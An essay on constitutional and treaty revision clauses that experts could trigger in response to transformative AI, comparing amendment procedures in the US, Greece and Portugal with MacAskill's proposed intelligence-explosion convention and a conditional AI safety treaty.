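# Exceptional constitutional revision clauses for transformative technology

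## How constitutions and treaties are changed, and what an exceptional clause would add

An exceptional revision clause allows a constitution or founding treaty to be changed through a special procedure, usually a faster one, once a designated body finds that an extraordinary event has happened. The debate about such clauses concerns transformative technology, especially very advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters fear that such technology could invalidate the assumptions behind a constitution before the normal amendment procedure can be completed. Opponents reply that the normal procedure is slow for good reasons, and that bypassing it is most dangerous when doing so seems most necessary.

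### Why constitutions are harder to change than ordinary law

A constitution creates the offices of a state, divides power among them and sets out rights that officials must respect. Elected governments make ordinary law within those limits. If a governing majority could amend the constitution as easily as it passes a budget, the constitution would not restrain it, and it could lengthen its own term or tilt the electoral rules. Böckenförde (2017) warns in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, that a procedure that is too easy leaves rights and institutions open to erosion by the government of the day, while one that is too hard blocks necessary reforms until the constitution loses its usefulness and legitimacy. Scholars call the difficulty of amendment constitutional rigidity. A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary law, or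 impossible to change.

Böckenförde counts adjustment to economic, technological and demographic change among the normal reasons for amending a constitution. So a defender of an exceptional clause has to show not only that a new technology matters a great deal, but also that the existing amendment procedure would fail to cope with it.

Most constitutions require a larger legislative majority for an amendment than for an ordinary bill, commonly three-fifths or two-thirds, so a government usually has to win over part of the opposition. The result can depend on whether the threshold applies to votes cast or to total membership. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain, the amendment has three-quarters of the votes cast but is seven votes short of two-thirds of the membership.

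Some countries split the decision between two parliaments with an election in between, which gives voters an indirect say. In Greece, which is now going through such a procedure, the first parliament chooses the provisions to revise and the next decides their content. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* explains that one of the two must act by a three-fifths majority and the other by a simple majority, in either order. The governing party submitted its package in June 2026, according to International IDEA's *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026). On 16 September every provision went forward to the next parliament, but none received 180 votes, three-fifths of the 300 seats, as Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reported. The parliament elected in 2027 will therefore need 180 votes for each change.

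About 40 per cent of constitutions provide for referendums on amendments. Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Japan put every amendment to the voters, while Austria and Spain require a referendum only for the most fundamental changes. Voters sometimes reject amendments that parliament has passed. On 10 February 2026, the Maldives parliament passed an amendment to hold presidential and parliamentary elections together, and the public rejected it by a wide margin on 4 April. Waiting periods are a milder check. Estonia and Italy have rules under which parliament votes again after about three months, and Greece allows no new amendment until five years after the last one.

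More than 70 constitutions have at least one unamendable provision, the strictest limit on constitutional change. Germany's constitution protects basic human rights this way, France's protects the republican form of government, and Honduras's protects the limit on presidential terms. India's Supreme Court reached a similar result without such a provision by ruling that amendments must preserve the constitution's "basic structure". Böckenförde warns that drafters cannot foresee what later generations will need, and that if a permanent ban becomes intolerable, nobody can remove it without overturning the whole constitutional settlement. South Africa's drafters avoided this problem by allowing amendments to their founding principles but requiring the support of three-quarters of the National Assembly instead of the usual two-thirds.

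Several constitutions already allow faster amendment when more legislators agree. Finland's parliament can amend in a single session with five-sixths of the vote, instead of waiting for an election and then needing two-thirds. Estonia's can do so in urgent cases with four-fifths of its members, and Portugal's can waive a five-year wait by the same fraction. None of the three requires anyone outside parliament to certify that something unusual has happened. An exceptional clause would open the faster route when a designated body finds that a particular event has occurred. In countries that already have a fast procedure, the clause would matter only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where that body is convinced but the required four-fifths or five-sixths of legislators are not.

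### Article V, step by step

Article V of the United States Constitution sets a demanding procedure for amendments. Two-thirds of the Senate and two-thirds of the House of Representatives must first vote to propose an amendment. If every member attends, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to the civics education site Annenberg Classroom, but the Supreme Court held in 1920 that two-thirds of the members present is enough, provided there is a quorum. The president has no part in the process. The Archivist of the United States sends the proposal to the state governors, who submit it to their legislatures, or to special state conventions if Congress has chosen that method. The amendment becomes part of the constitution as soon as three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) have ratified it, according to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, so any 13 states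 can block it.

The legislatures of 34 states can also oblige Congress to call a convention for proposing amendments. No amendment has come about this way, and basic questions about the procedure remain open. *Mode of Amendment* (2017), the Government Publishing Office's annotated edition of Article V, lists several, including whether a convention must keep to the subject for which the states called it. Designers of any new revision procedure should expect similar uncertainty, since nobody settles such questions until someone tries to use the procedure.

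Congress has sent 33 proposed amendments to the states, which have ratified 27. Other proposals fail in Congress. A ban on burning the flag fell one vote short in the Senate, although every state had signalled that it would ratify, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*. Article V sets no deadline for ratification, and an amendment on congressional pay proposed in 1789 was ratified in 1992. Congress has set a seven-year limit on nearly every proposal since the Eighteenth Amendment. Article V also permanently bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

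Under the US Constitution, Congress proposes amendments "whenever two thirds of both Houses shall deem it necessary", which requires a finding of need. In 1789 the House of Representatives ignored a suggestion that the two houses first resolve that amendments were necessary and only then consider particular texts. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress shows it considers an amendment necessary by proposing it. American law therefore treats the vote on the text as the finding of need. An exceptional clause would separate the finding from the vote, and could assign the finding to a different body.

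### Amendment, replacement and interpretation

An amendment changes parts of a constitution and keeps the rest. Replacement introduces a new constitution, and some countries make this harder than amendment. Austria and Spain require a referendum, while Bulgaria and Costa Rica require an elected constituent assembly. The rationale is that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to replace it. Replacement can take years or weeks. Thai voters agreed in February 2026 to have a new constitution drafted, but two more referendums must follow, which International IDEA estimates could take at least two more years. Early in 2026, Kazakhstan's leaders unveiled a draft constitution that expands the president's powers, and they had won a referendum on it by 15 March.

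Courts can also change what a constitution means without changing its words. Böckenförde observes that judges do this more where formal amendment is harder. In the United States, his example, amendments are few, but the Supreme Court frequently changes how it reads the text, especially where the wording is vague. Reinterpretation requires no supermajority or special trigger, but the text must be loose enough to allow the new reading.

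Treaties and changes to them depend on the consent of states, because no legislature stands above states to impose obligations. The default rules for amendment are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Under Article 40, a proposal to amend a multilateral treaty must go to all its parties, and each may take part in the negotiation, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. The old text continues to govern relations between those states and any that decline, so two versions of a treaty can be in force at once. Article 34 adds that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

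These rules are only defaults, though. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the founders of a treaty could all agree at the outset to be bound by any later amendment that a stated majority adopts after a stated event. An exceptional clause could give this advance consent, but it would not bind states that had stayed outside the treaty.

### What makes a shock "paradigm-level"

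Courts often apply constitutional law to new technology without needing an amendment. For example, a court can decide whether a guarantee of private correspondence covers email because email, like a letter, has a sender, a recipient and sometimes an official who wants to read it. A paradigm-level shock, by contrast, is a development that undermines the assumptions behind the existing rules, so that applying them more carefully no longer helps.

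The idea draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued in 1962 that scientists work for long stretches within a shared framework, or paradigm, until a crisis leads them to adopt another. Avbelj (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society*, applies this to government. He hypothesizes that technological development disrupts conventional social life as discoveries disrupt scientific knowledge, and that the concepts by which a society governs itself then become obsolete. He thinks the assumption most at risk is that only humans shape the social world. Modern constitutional thought treats "the people" as the source of all authority and the individual human being as the holder of rights. Avbelj imagines artificial subjects that share in self-government with humans and perhaps even in the power to make constitutions. A court could hardly settle whether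 to include them by reading the word "citizen" more broadly, because its own authority comes from the people, and the dispute would be about who the people are.

This gives a revision clause only part of what it needs. A clause also needs an event that somebody can recognise, and the shifts Avbelj describes have no date and are closer to gradual change. He says that modern society took more than 200 years to form and that old institutions often survive alongside new ones. In 2024 he also held that AI had already made conventional theories of constitutionalism obsolete, though he judged the technology still "weak". He writes as a theorist and proposes no revision clause, and much of his argument is forecast.

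### The five parts of an exceptional clause

Anyone who drafts a clause of this kind has to settle five things:

- The trigger, which is the event or finding that opens the special route. It could be a set of measurable thresholds or a looser standard that calls for judgement.
- The recognising body, which decides whether the event has happened. This could be a court, a legislature, an official or a panel of experts. The philosopher William MacAskill would use an expert panel to declare the start of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of technological progress driven by AI itself; his proposal for a global convention appears under January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*.
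- The procedure opened: a lower majority, one parliament instead of two, or a specially convened assembly. Drafters also have to say whether it permits only amendment or replacement as well.
- Limits on what may be changed, either as a list of provisions open to revision or as a list of provisions that stay closed.
- Expiry, meaning the date or condition on which the route closes. A cautious drafter might add that changes made through it lapse unless the ordinary procedure later confirms them.

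Belgium has something close to the last two parts. A Belgian amendment normally requires a declaration that certain provisions need revision, then a dissolution of parliament and an election, and finally a two-thirds vote with two-thirds of the members present. A transitional provision in Article 195 let the parliament of June 2010 skip the dissolution, but only for fifteen listed parts of the constitution and only during its term. The two-thirds requirement stayed. The parties used this provision to pass a major reform of the Belgian federation, which transferred powers worth about 20 billion euros. The trigger was different, because politicians opened the route to pass a particular reform and no one had to recognise any outside event.

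An emergency power lets a government suspend certain rules temporarily, while a revision power changes the text of the rules, and the change remains after the circumstances that prompted it have passed. Many constitutions ban amendments during a state of emergency or martial law; Böckenförde names Cambodia and Estonia as examples. The fear is that officials will exploit public alarm to gain power while debate and opposition are weak. In 2020, members of the Polish president's party cited the coronavirus crisis in proposing to lengthen the presidential term by two years, but the proposal failed because it lacked a two-thirds majority.

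Those bans could conflict with an exceptional clause. A technological shock severe enough to trigger the clause might also lead a government to declare an emergency, and the ban would then block the revision that the clause allows. Drafters would have to specify which rule prevails.

No constitution in force appears to contain a revision clause triggered by scientific recognition of a technology. None of the many alternative amendment routes Böckenförde describes depends on a finding by experts. International IDEA's survey of constitutional change up to 30 June 2026 covers new provisions on cash, abortion and term limits, but no clause of this kind. Neither publication was a search for such clauses, so an obscure example could exist. For now, evidence about how one would work has to come from related legal mechanisms.

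Supporters of an exceptional clause want a special revision procedure that becomes available when experts recognise a transformative development. Defenders of ordinary amendment and interpretation argue that legislatures and courts can absorb even a very large shock with existing procedures. Advocates of scheduled review want the parties to re-examine the rules at fixed intervals, so that nobody needs to identify the decisive moment. Opponents of any exceptional procedure argue that a shortcut invites abuse and that ordinary safeguards matter most in a crisis.

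## The case for a revision triggered by expert recognition

The case for an exceptional clause rests on timing. Lawmakers who write rules for very advanced AI today have to guess what the technology will do, and will probably get much of it wrong. If they wait until it arrives, one state or company may already be strong enough to ignore the rules. Working harder on the rules now does not solve this, because the knowledge lawmakers need is likely to appear at about the same time as the power they want to restrain. Supporters conclude that lawmakers should settle the revision procedure now and leave most of the content until experts find that it is time to revise.

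Delays in constitutional revision matter more when technology changes quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Problems that would normally reach governments a generation apart would then arrive almost together. A revision procedure like Greece's, which requires an election partway through, could take up much of the time available to deal with them.

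### MacAskill's convention, step by step

*A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a short research note by MacAskill, is the fullest version of the idea. The research group Forethought published it on 26 January 2026 in a series on whether governments should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. Forethought suggests that the convention could make a joint AGI project more likely but seems desirable in any case. The convention would draft treaties, not amend any constitution, but the proposal is still the closest match to an exceptional clause because it fixes a trigger, a recognising body and a procedure in advance.

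MacAskill's plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts makes the final decision on whether it has been reached, guided by benchmarks that could cover the performance of AI systems, investment in AI and the state of the wider economy. The panel is needed because a fixed number may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the benchmarks give the panel a standard to answer to. But MacAskill leaves open who appoints the panel, how many members must agree and whether anyone can overrule them. These gaps matter, as OpenAI and Microsoft discovered after tying terms of their partnership to the arrival of AGI.

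The United States promises in advance to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month once the panel makes its declaration, and it hosts the convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). MacAskill regards the United States, China and some European countries as the key participants.

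In the Forethought note, the visiting delegates provide input, but the United States probably still makes the decisions, because MacAskill doubts that it would accept anything else. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries could become members partly as a reward for siding against the Axis powers, but the United States wrote almost the whole text of the Charter. He thinks a plan that gave other countries more power would be much less feasible politically.

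The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have little or no regulation at present. Some concern AI itself:

- limits on further development, which might work indirectly through limits on energy use
- investment in safety
- whether superintelligent systems should be in a few hands or many, and what guardrails they need before release

Other treaties would deal with things that AI makes valuable or possible, such as deuterium from the oceans for fusion power, sea surface and space for solar power, new weapons of mass destruction, and very advanced persuasion or surveillance. A further group, close to constitutional law, would cover the protection of democracy once rulers no longer need human soldiers or police, the economic power of people whose labour nobody needs, and the rights of digital beings. The last of these raises the dispute Avbelj foresees about who "the people" are.

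MacAskill wants one convention for all of this because the issues will come up together and affect one another, and because nobody has thought of some of them yet. If each issue had its own convention, none would cover a wholly new problem. The drawback is that a single convention would have a very full agenda for one month.

### Early enough and late enough

The panel should make its declaration before AI poses a serious risk of taking over or causing another catastrophe, and before one country is far more powerful than all the others. Rivals must still be able to credibly threaten to steal algorithmic secrets, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. The panel should also wait until an intelligence explosion is clearly possible in the near future, so that ordinary politicians can plan around it, and until AI systems can give real help with deliberation.

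There may be no moment that meets all of these conditions. AI that can help delegates negotiate a dozen treaties in a month may also be able to help someone design a weapon, in which case the period MacAskill wants would never occur. He presents the conditions as ideals and does not try to show that they are compatible. AI specialists on the panel could judge a benchmark result, but they have no particular insight into whether Washington still takes China's threats seriously or whether legislators are ready to act. To assess both sides of the condition, the panel would also need diplomats and military analysts.

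MacAskill also accepts the objection that the plan helps mainly if the acceleration takes months or a few years. If it took days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took much longer, ordinary politics could cope. He considers the middle case the most likely, without arguing for it in the note, and adds that states could agree beforehand that the pause would begin as soon as the panel makes its declaration. He says only that calling the convention in the slow case would have no significant downside. This dismisses the slow case too quickly because, as a reader commented under the note, governments might neglect gradual dangers while they wait for a declaration that never comes, or the declaration might come too early.

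### Why supporters want a single date

A process that speeds up gradually gives politicians no particular day on which to act. The declaration would create one, which MacAskill thinks would make it easier for politicians to respond and for civil society to rally. It would also give think tanks a reason to prepare, because they would know that someone was going to need draft treaties. This seems to be the most original part of his case, and it does not require the date to be scientifically exact. A voting age of 18 is useful even though nobody matures overnight. But a panel's finding is harder to verify than a birthday, so governments and companies that disliked the finding could dispute it.

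A sceptic might object that the date adds nothing, because leaders who see the intelligence explosion coming will meet anyway, and those who do not will refuse to pause when the panel tells them to. MacAskill answers that advocacy can change how many leaders see it coming and how well they respond. That is plausible, but it means the clause's value depends partly on the campaign that goes with it.

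Pausing at this date would also sacrifice little of the leading country's advantage. Suppose the United States leads its nearest rival by six months. A one-month pause would cut that lead to five months if the rival carried on, and leave it unchanged if the rival paused too. MacAskill expects the real lead to be longer than a month, but concedes that if it were only a few months, even a short pause might give up too much of it. The participants could also extend the convention beyond a month, or use it to postpone particular steps that would be hard to reverse, such as claims on resources in space.

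MacAskill gives two reasons why the leading country might pause even if it could take everything by continuing. A pause, he argues, lowers the risk that others steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Political leaders, who are already at the top, also have reason to fear an upheaval they cannot predict. These are decent reasons for an American president to promise a pause, but weaker reasons for a later president to keep that promise once the declaration has come and victory looks close.

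MacAskill relies mainly on a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists" to hold the United States to its promise. Its members would agree to work past the threshold only if the country followed the plan. He does not specify what legal form the American commitment would take. A president can reverse a predecessor's policy, and Congress can repeal a statute. An entrenched constitutional clause would bind later governments more firmly, which favors the constitutional version of the idea, but adding one to the US Constitution would first require the approval of 38 states.

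### A treaty that halts development instead

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other plans for international agreements and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which uses a trigger for a different purpose. In the first of the treaty's two stages, a developer automatically comes under oversight by training a model with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

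Crossing that line would subject the model to audits but would not by itself halt development. AI Safety Institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) or other public bodies would evaluate the model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. If they determined that the risk was unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused.

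In MacAskill's plan, one finding about the state of the world stops all American frontier development for a month and starts a negotiation. Under the treaty, a finding about a particular model stops work on that model indefinitely but does not reopen the treaty. The institutes could revise only the computation threshold and the method of calculating it. This is delegated updating, which changes a treaty's technical terms by a simpler procedure than full amendment. The treaty therefore supports the claim that experts could hold a power to trigger drastic action, but it is only a partial model for a clause that changes the rules themselves.

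Proposed compute thresholds also differ widely, even though such a number looks technical. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed regulating models above 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge chose 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. Any threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months.

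The second stage depends on judgement, and the tests behind that judgement are immature. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He recommends working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. This is good advice for designing either kind of trigger, since a government is unlikely to stop development over a finding that convinces only specialists.

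Scholefield and colleagues want the United States and China to join, and they leave member states to enforce a pause. They also admit that the public and policymakers may respond only after concrete harm. If they are right, governments may refuse to adopt any trigger until after such harm, when there will be less chance to commit in advance.

*The Cincinnatus Problem*, a much rougher sketch by the independent researcher Lucas Assis, borrows from the Roman dictatorship. In his scheme, two-thirds of each of two bodies can activate a crisis authority for exactly 72 hours. The authority cannot rewrite the charter, so it is an emergency power and not a route to revision. Everyone who votes for activation immediately gives up their institutional posts until the outcome is known, which would discourage frivolous use and perhaps necessary use too. Like the designs by MacAskill and by Scholefield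 and colleagues, this one is less detailed about the trigger than about what follows it. Assis leaves the activation thresholds to a later working group, although he says they are "where it either works or fails in practice". MacAskill gives no values for his benchmarks, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the level of their computation threshold to further research.

### Portugal's extraordinary revision

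The nearest constitutional precedent with a record of use is in Portugal. The parliament, the Assembly of the Republic, must normally wait five years after an ordinary revision before revising the constitution again, but Article 284 lets it assume "extraordinary revision powers" sooner by a four-fifths vote (Neto, Leão and colleagues, 2021, in *The International Review of Constitutional Reform*). Amendments then need a two-thirds majority. With 230 seats, that means 184 votes to begin a revision early and 154 to pass an amendment.

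Pérez Ayala (2007) explains in *Tres décadas de evolución constitucional en Portugal* that an "extraordinary" revision differs from an ordinary one only in its timing, since both need the same final majority. Both must also respect the constitution's list of protected principles, which includes citizens' rights, the separation of powers and regular elections. Portugal has relaxed only the rule about timing, which is a more cautious design than a clause that also lowers the majority.

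The Assembly used the route for three of the seven revisions it made between 1976 and 2005. Marques Guedes and Pereira Coutinho (2006), in *O Processo de Integração Europeia e a Constituição Portuguesa*, trace each of them to a commitment outside Portugal:

- In 1992 the Assembly prepared the constitution for the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union and required its members to share sovereign powers. The Assembly had completed an ordinary revision only three years earlier.
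- In 2001 the purpose was mainly to reconcile the constitution with the statute of the International Criminal Court. The Assembly also loosened some guarantees on expulsion and extradition to allow for European cooperation in criminal justice.
- In 2005 the Assembly wanted to hold a referendum on the proposed European constitutional treaty. The Constitutional Court had rejected the planned question in December 2004 because it was not objective, clear and precise enough, so the Assembly set out to let voters decide on the text of the treaty itself.

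Portugal's experience offers supporters of an exceptional clause some encouragement. The 1992 case resembles the situation they have in mind, since an outside development made parts of the constitution unworkable before the normal interval had passed, and parliament adapted the text in time. Pérez Ayala describes all three revisions as limited in aim, mostly to European and international matters, and none became a general rewriting of the constitution. Portugal's two main parties, the Socialists and the Social Democrats, supported all seven revisions, which probably explains why a four-fifths majority was attainable. A country with a more divided parliament might never reach it.

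The 2005 revision is less reassuring because it shows that a special procedure can continue after the reason for opening it has gone. European governments suspended ratification of the treaty that June, after French and Dutch voters had rejected it, so the planned referendum could not take place. The Assembly passed its amendment anyway, and Portugal can now hold referendums on future EU treaties. The result was harmless and arguably useful, but drafters who want to prevent a procedure from continuing in this way need an expiry rule tied to the trigger.

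The comparison with Portugal does not extend to the trigger. Article 284 requires 184 votes but no finding of any kind. The events behind the three revisions were also easy to recognise, because everyone knew when governments had signed the Maastricht Treaty, for example. Portugal's experience is therefore evidence about what parliaments do when they are allowed to revise early, but not about whether a scientific panel could decide when to allow it.

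The Portuguese route may soon matter again. The party Chega says that it has agreed with the Social Democrats to begin a revision in January 2027, according to Jornal Económico's *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional* (2026). Its proposals include a constitutional guarantee of a full pension at 65 or after 40 years of contributions. The last ordinary revision was in 2004, so this one needs no special majority to begin. If it succeeds in 2027, a new five-year wait will start, and until 2032 the Assembly would need 184 votes to reopen the text in response to a technological shock.

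Preparations for the revision have already produced a dispute about who controls when it opens. The thirty-day period for submitting rival drafts starts only when the Assembly's president admits the first one. In May he sent Chega's draft to parliament's legal auditor instead, because of doubts about whether it respected the protected principles. The Socialists objected that he could only admit or refuse it. An expert panel could delay a revision in the same way, by neither confirming nor denying that the trigger had been met, unless the clause required it to answer by a deadline.

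### Why not write the rules now?

MacAskill considers the most compelling major alternative to his plan to be that governments could regulate each issue as soon as possible, even minimally, and put no political effort into arranging a future meeting. In the Forethought note, he answers that they would lose three advantages of waiting: better knowledge of how events will unfold, help from more capable AI, and more people taking the problem seriously. He adds that a planned convention would lead to more regulation beforehand, much as most of the work on a new country's constitution often takes place well before its convention.

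The argument from knowledge applies to only part of his agenda. Nobody can sensibly draft a treaty on a weapon that nobody has imagined. But Scholefield and colleagues identify several measures that governments could adopt soon, including security audits of AI developers, reporting of harmful incidents, and a duty on cloud computing companies to know who their customers are. Legislatures need not wait for an intelligence explosion to require any of these. Some of them would also supply evidence that an expert panel would later need.

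Help from AI is a less certain benefit. The delegates would be relying on AI systems while deciding how to restrict AI, and they would have to trust the advice before anyone had settled how to check it. MacAskill himself argued earlier, with Moorhouse, that people cannot always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, and that there are useful things to do today. That is compatible with taking advice from AI, which is not the same as delegating to it, but together the two positions support acting now wherever the subject is clear enough.

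The last advantage, wider support, could become a disadvantage. By the time the panel makes its declaration, more people will believe in the intelligence explosion, but they will also have a better idea of who will profit from it. A government has more reason to accept even-handed rules when it does not know whether its own companies will win than when it knows they are ahead. MacAskill tries to address this by asking the panel to act before any country is dominant, so the whole argument for waiting depends on the panel's timing.

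His comparison with constitution-making is the best part of the reply, though it supports his critics more than he acknowledges. If most of the drafting comes before the convention, writing substantive rules now is the main work, and the convention is a deadline for adopting and correcting them. Under his plan, if the delegates fail to agree and don't extend the pause, development resumes after a month without the treaties meant to govern it. Provisional rules adopted beforehand would still be in force. The stronger proposal is therefore to enact such rules where governments already understand the problem, and to let the experts' finding open them to revision. This is also closer to an exceptional revision clause in the strict sense, which needs an existing text to revise.

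## The case for ordinary amendment and interpretation, and how fast they have been

Defenders of ordinary amendment would also write rules early, but they see no need for a panel, a trigger or a special procedure for revising them. They want legislators to put general principles into the constitution by the normal route and leave courts and later legislatures to apply them to new technology. If the normal route is too slow, they would make amendment easier on all subjects, because a country that cannot amend its constitution in time for AI probably cannot do so for other large changes either.

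The case for an exceptional clause depends on how slow ordinary amendment and interpretation have been, which we can check because both rely on institutions with a long record.

### Principles that do not depend on a particular technology

In March 1991 Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, proposed an amendment to the US Constitution at a conference on computers and civil liberties. The amendment would have required judges to apply the existing protections of speech, assembly, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches "without regard to the technological method or medium" through which people handle information. Tribe wanted to stop judges from treating these rights as weaker when information was electronic rather than on paper, not to create new rights for computer users.

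The proposal was never adopted, but courts have since provided much of what he wanted. In 1997, for example, the Supreme Court gave speech on the internet the same strong protection as speech in print. Defenders of ordinary interpretation favour examples like this, where the old text was good enough.

A broad principle lasts longer than a narrow rule, but it may also settle disputes that its drafters never considered. Tribe's wording shows this risk. It covered the technology by which information is "generated" as well as stored or sent, which was a sensible precaution in 1991. Today an AI company could cite the word "generated" to argue that a chatbot's output deserves the full protection of human speech, a question hardly anyone had in mind then.

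Chile adopted a principle of this kind in 2021. Its congress amended the constitutional guarantee of physical and mental integrity to require that scientific and technological development serve people, and that the law protect brain activity and information derived from it. Lawyers call such protections neurorights. Senators introduced the bill in October 2020, and it became part of the constitution about a year later. Guido Girardi, a leading sponsor of the amendment, bought a headset that records electrical signals from the brain and sued its maker, the American company Emotiv, over the data the company had stored. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

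So a general clause led to an enforceable order within two years, and nobody had to certify that neurotechnology had reached some threshold. The case was an easy test, though, because one customer wanted one company to delete one set of recordings. The clause would give a judge much less help in deciding whether a government may hand its tax administration to an AI system. The small amendment remained in force even though Chile's voters rejected two drafts of a whole new constitution, in 2022 and 2023.

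In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours civil liberties legislation and perhaps an amendment to the US Constitution to guard against AI surveillance. The government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently this mattered little because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe and analyse them, and build up a picture of which citizens are loyal. Amodei mentions the amendment almost in passing and drafts no text, so his essay is slight evidence of support for this route. His example is still useful because American courts have faced similar problems.

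### How long courts have taken

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that federal agents who tapped telephone lines had not carried out a search, since they had not entered anyone's property or taken anything. It abandoned this view 39 years later, in a 1967 case about a bugged telephone booth. Callers had some protection from 1934, when Congress restricted wiretapping through ordinary legislation.

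The Court has been quicker with digital data. In 2014 it ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. In 2018 it extended the warrant requirement to records of where a person's phone has been. The government had obtained 127 days of these records about a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his phone company. Under earlier decisions, people lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a business, and applying those decisions mechanically would have favoured the police. The majority reasoned instead that nobody could have tracked a suspect so closely and cheaply in the past, and that new technology should not reduce the privacy people used to have.

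A later court could apply the same reasoning to the mass analysis of public conversations, but that is uncertain because Carpenter was decided by five votes to four. The ruling was also slow. The location records dated from 2010 and 2011, and the Court ruled in 2018, about seven years later. Judges have to wait for somebody to bring a dispute, which then has to pass through the lower courts. That delay may be tolerable for a phone company's records, which changed little between 2011 and 2018, but it would be long for an AI system that the police had replaced several times before the ruling.

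Interpretation cannot solve some problems. The Fourth Amendment, for instance, restrains officials but does not stop a company from analysing its customers' conversations. Albert (2022), in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, describes another limit, which he takes from the law professor Sanford Levinson. Judges can reinterpret open phrases such as "due process" and "equal protection", and a new reading of the latter ended legal segregation. But they cannot reinterpret what Levinson calls "hard-wired" provisions, such as the rule that gives each state two senators, because nobody can reasonably disagree about what they mean.

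This distinction is a good guide to where the defenders' case is strong. Many of the harms people expect from AI involve privacy, speech or fair treatment, where constitutional language tends to be loose. But if AI let a president run the federal government with a few hundred loyal staff, and Americans wanted to respond by shortening the presidential term, no court could make that change. Nor could a court comfortably settle Avbelj's question of whether artificial subjects belong to "the people". The speed of formal amendment matters for changes like these, and Greece is a current example.

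### Greece's AI clause

The Greek government wants to add an Article 5B on artificial intelligence to the constitution. In English its wording begins: "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest requires that risks be reduced and benefits realised. The clause creates no new office and sets no deadline, so its effect would depend on what legislators and judges made of it. The procedure has gone as follows:

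- February 2026: Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced the revision. His list, as Mareta (2026) gives it in *Greece is revising its constitution*, put the regulation of AI alongside private universities, a single six-year presidential term, a permanent fiscal balance and the end of permanent tenure for civil servants.
- 7 May: Mitsotakis presented the proposals to his party's members of parliament. He called AI a "great revolution" that the constitution must place at the service of freedom and well-being, according to AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026).
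- 27 July: In the first vote the AI clause received 161 votes in favour and 94 against, while 39 members voted "present". That was more than the 151 needed to keep it alive, but 180 would have let the next parliament adopt it with only 151. Most of the other proposals received between 158 and 161, as the Greek news site News.gr reported.
- 16 September: In the second vote the clause again received 161 votes, with 95 against and 37 "present", according to Skai.gr.
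- Spring 2027: Mitsotakis expects the next election then, European Pravda reported in June. The new parliament may adopt the clause in its opening session, but only with 180 votes.

Article 110, reproduced in English in Constitute Project's *Greece 1975 (rev. 2019)*, sets the rules behind these dates. At least fifty members must propose a revision, and parliament must hold two ballots at least a month apart. Another revision must wait five years from the completion of the last one. If the next parliament completes this revision in 2027, Greece could not correct the AI clause before 2032. If it rejects everything, there would apparently be no new waiting period, since no revision would have been completed.

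The clause is 19 votes short of the 180 it will need next time, but it could still pass. According to Skai.gr, members who vote "present" in this procedure are declining to take a position for now, and their votes do not count as a condemnation. If every "present" in September had been a yes, the clause would have had 198 votes, but the members who will decide have not been elected yet.

Greek parties also have a reason unrelated to AI to hold back their votes. Because the second parliament settles the content, a party that helps a proposal reach 180 votes lets the next government write the final text with a bare majority. For example, *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* recounts that in 2019 the left-wing government's parliament approved a change to the rules for electing the president in a way that let the incoming right-wing majority revise them as it liked. Other proposals from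 the left, including referendums on citizens' initiative, failed after the election. An opposition party that liked the AI clause in 2026 could still have sensibly refused to help it reach 180 votes.

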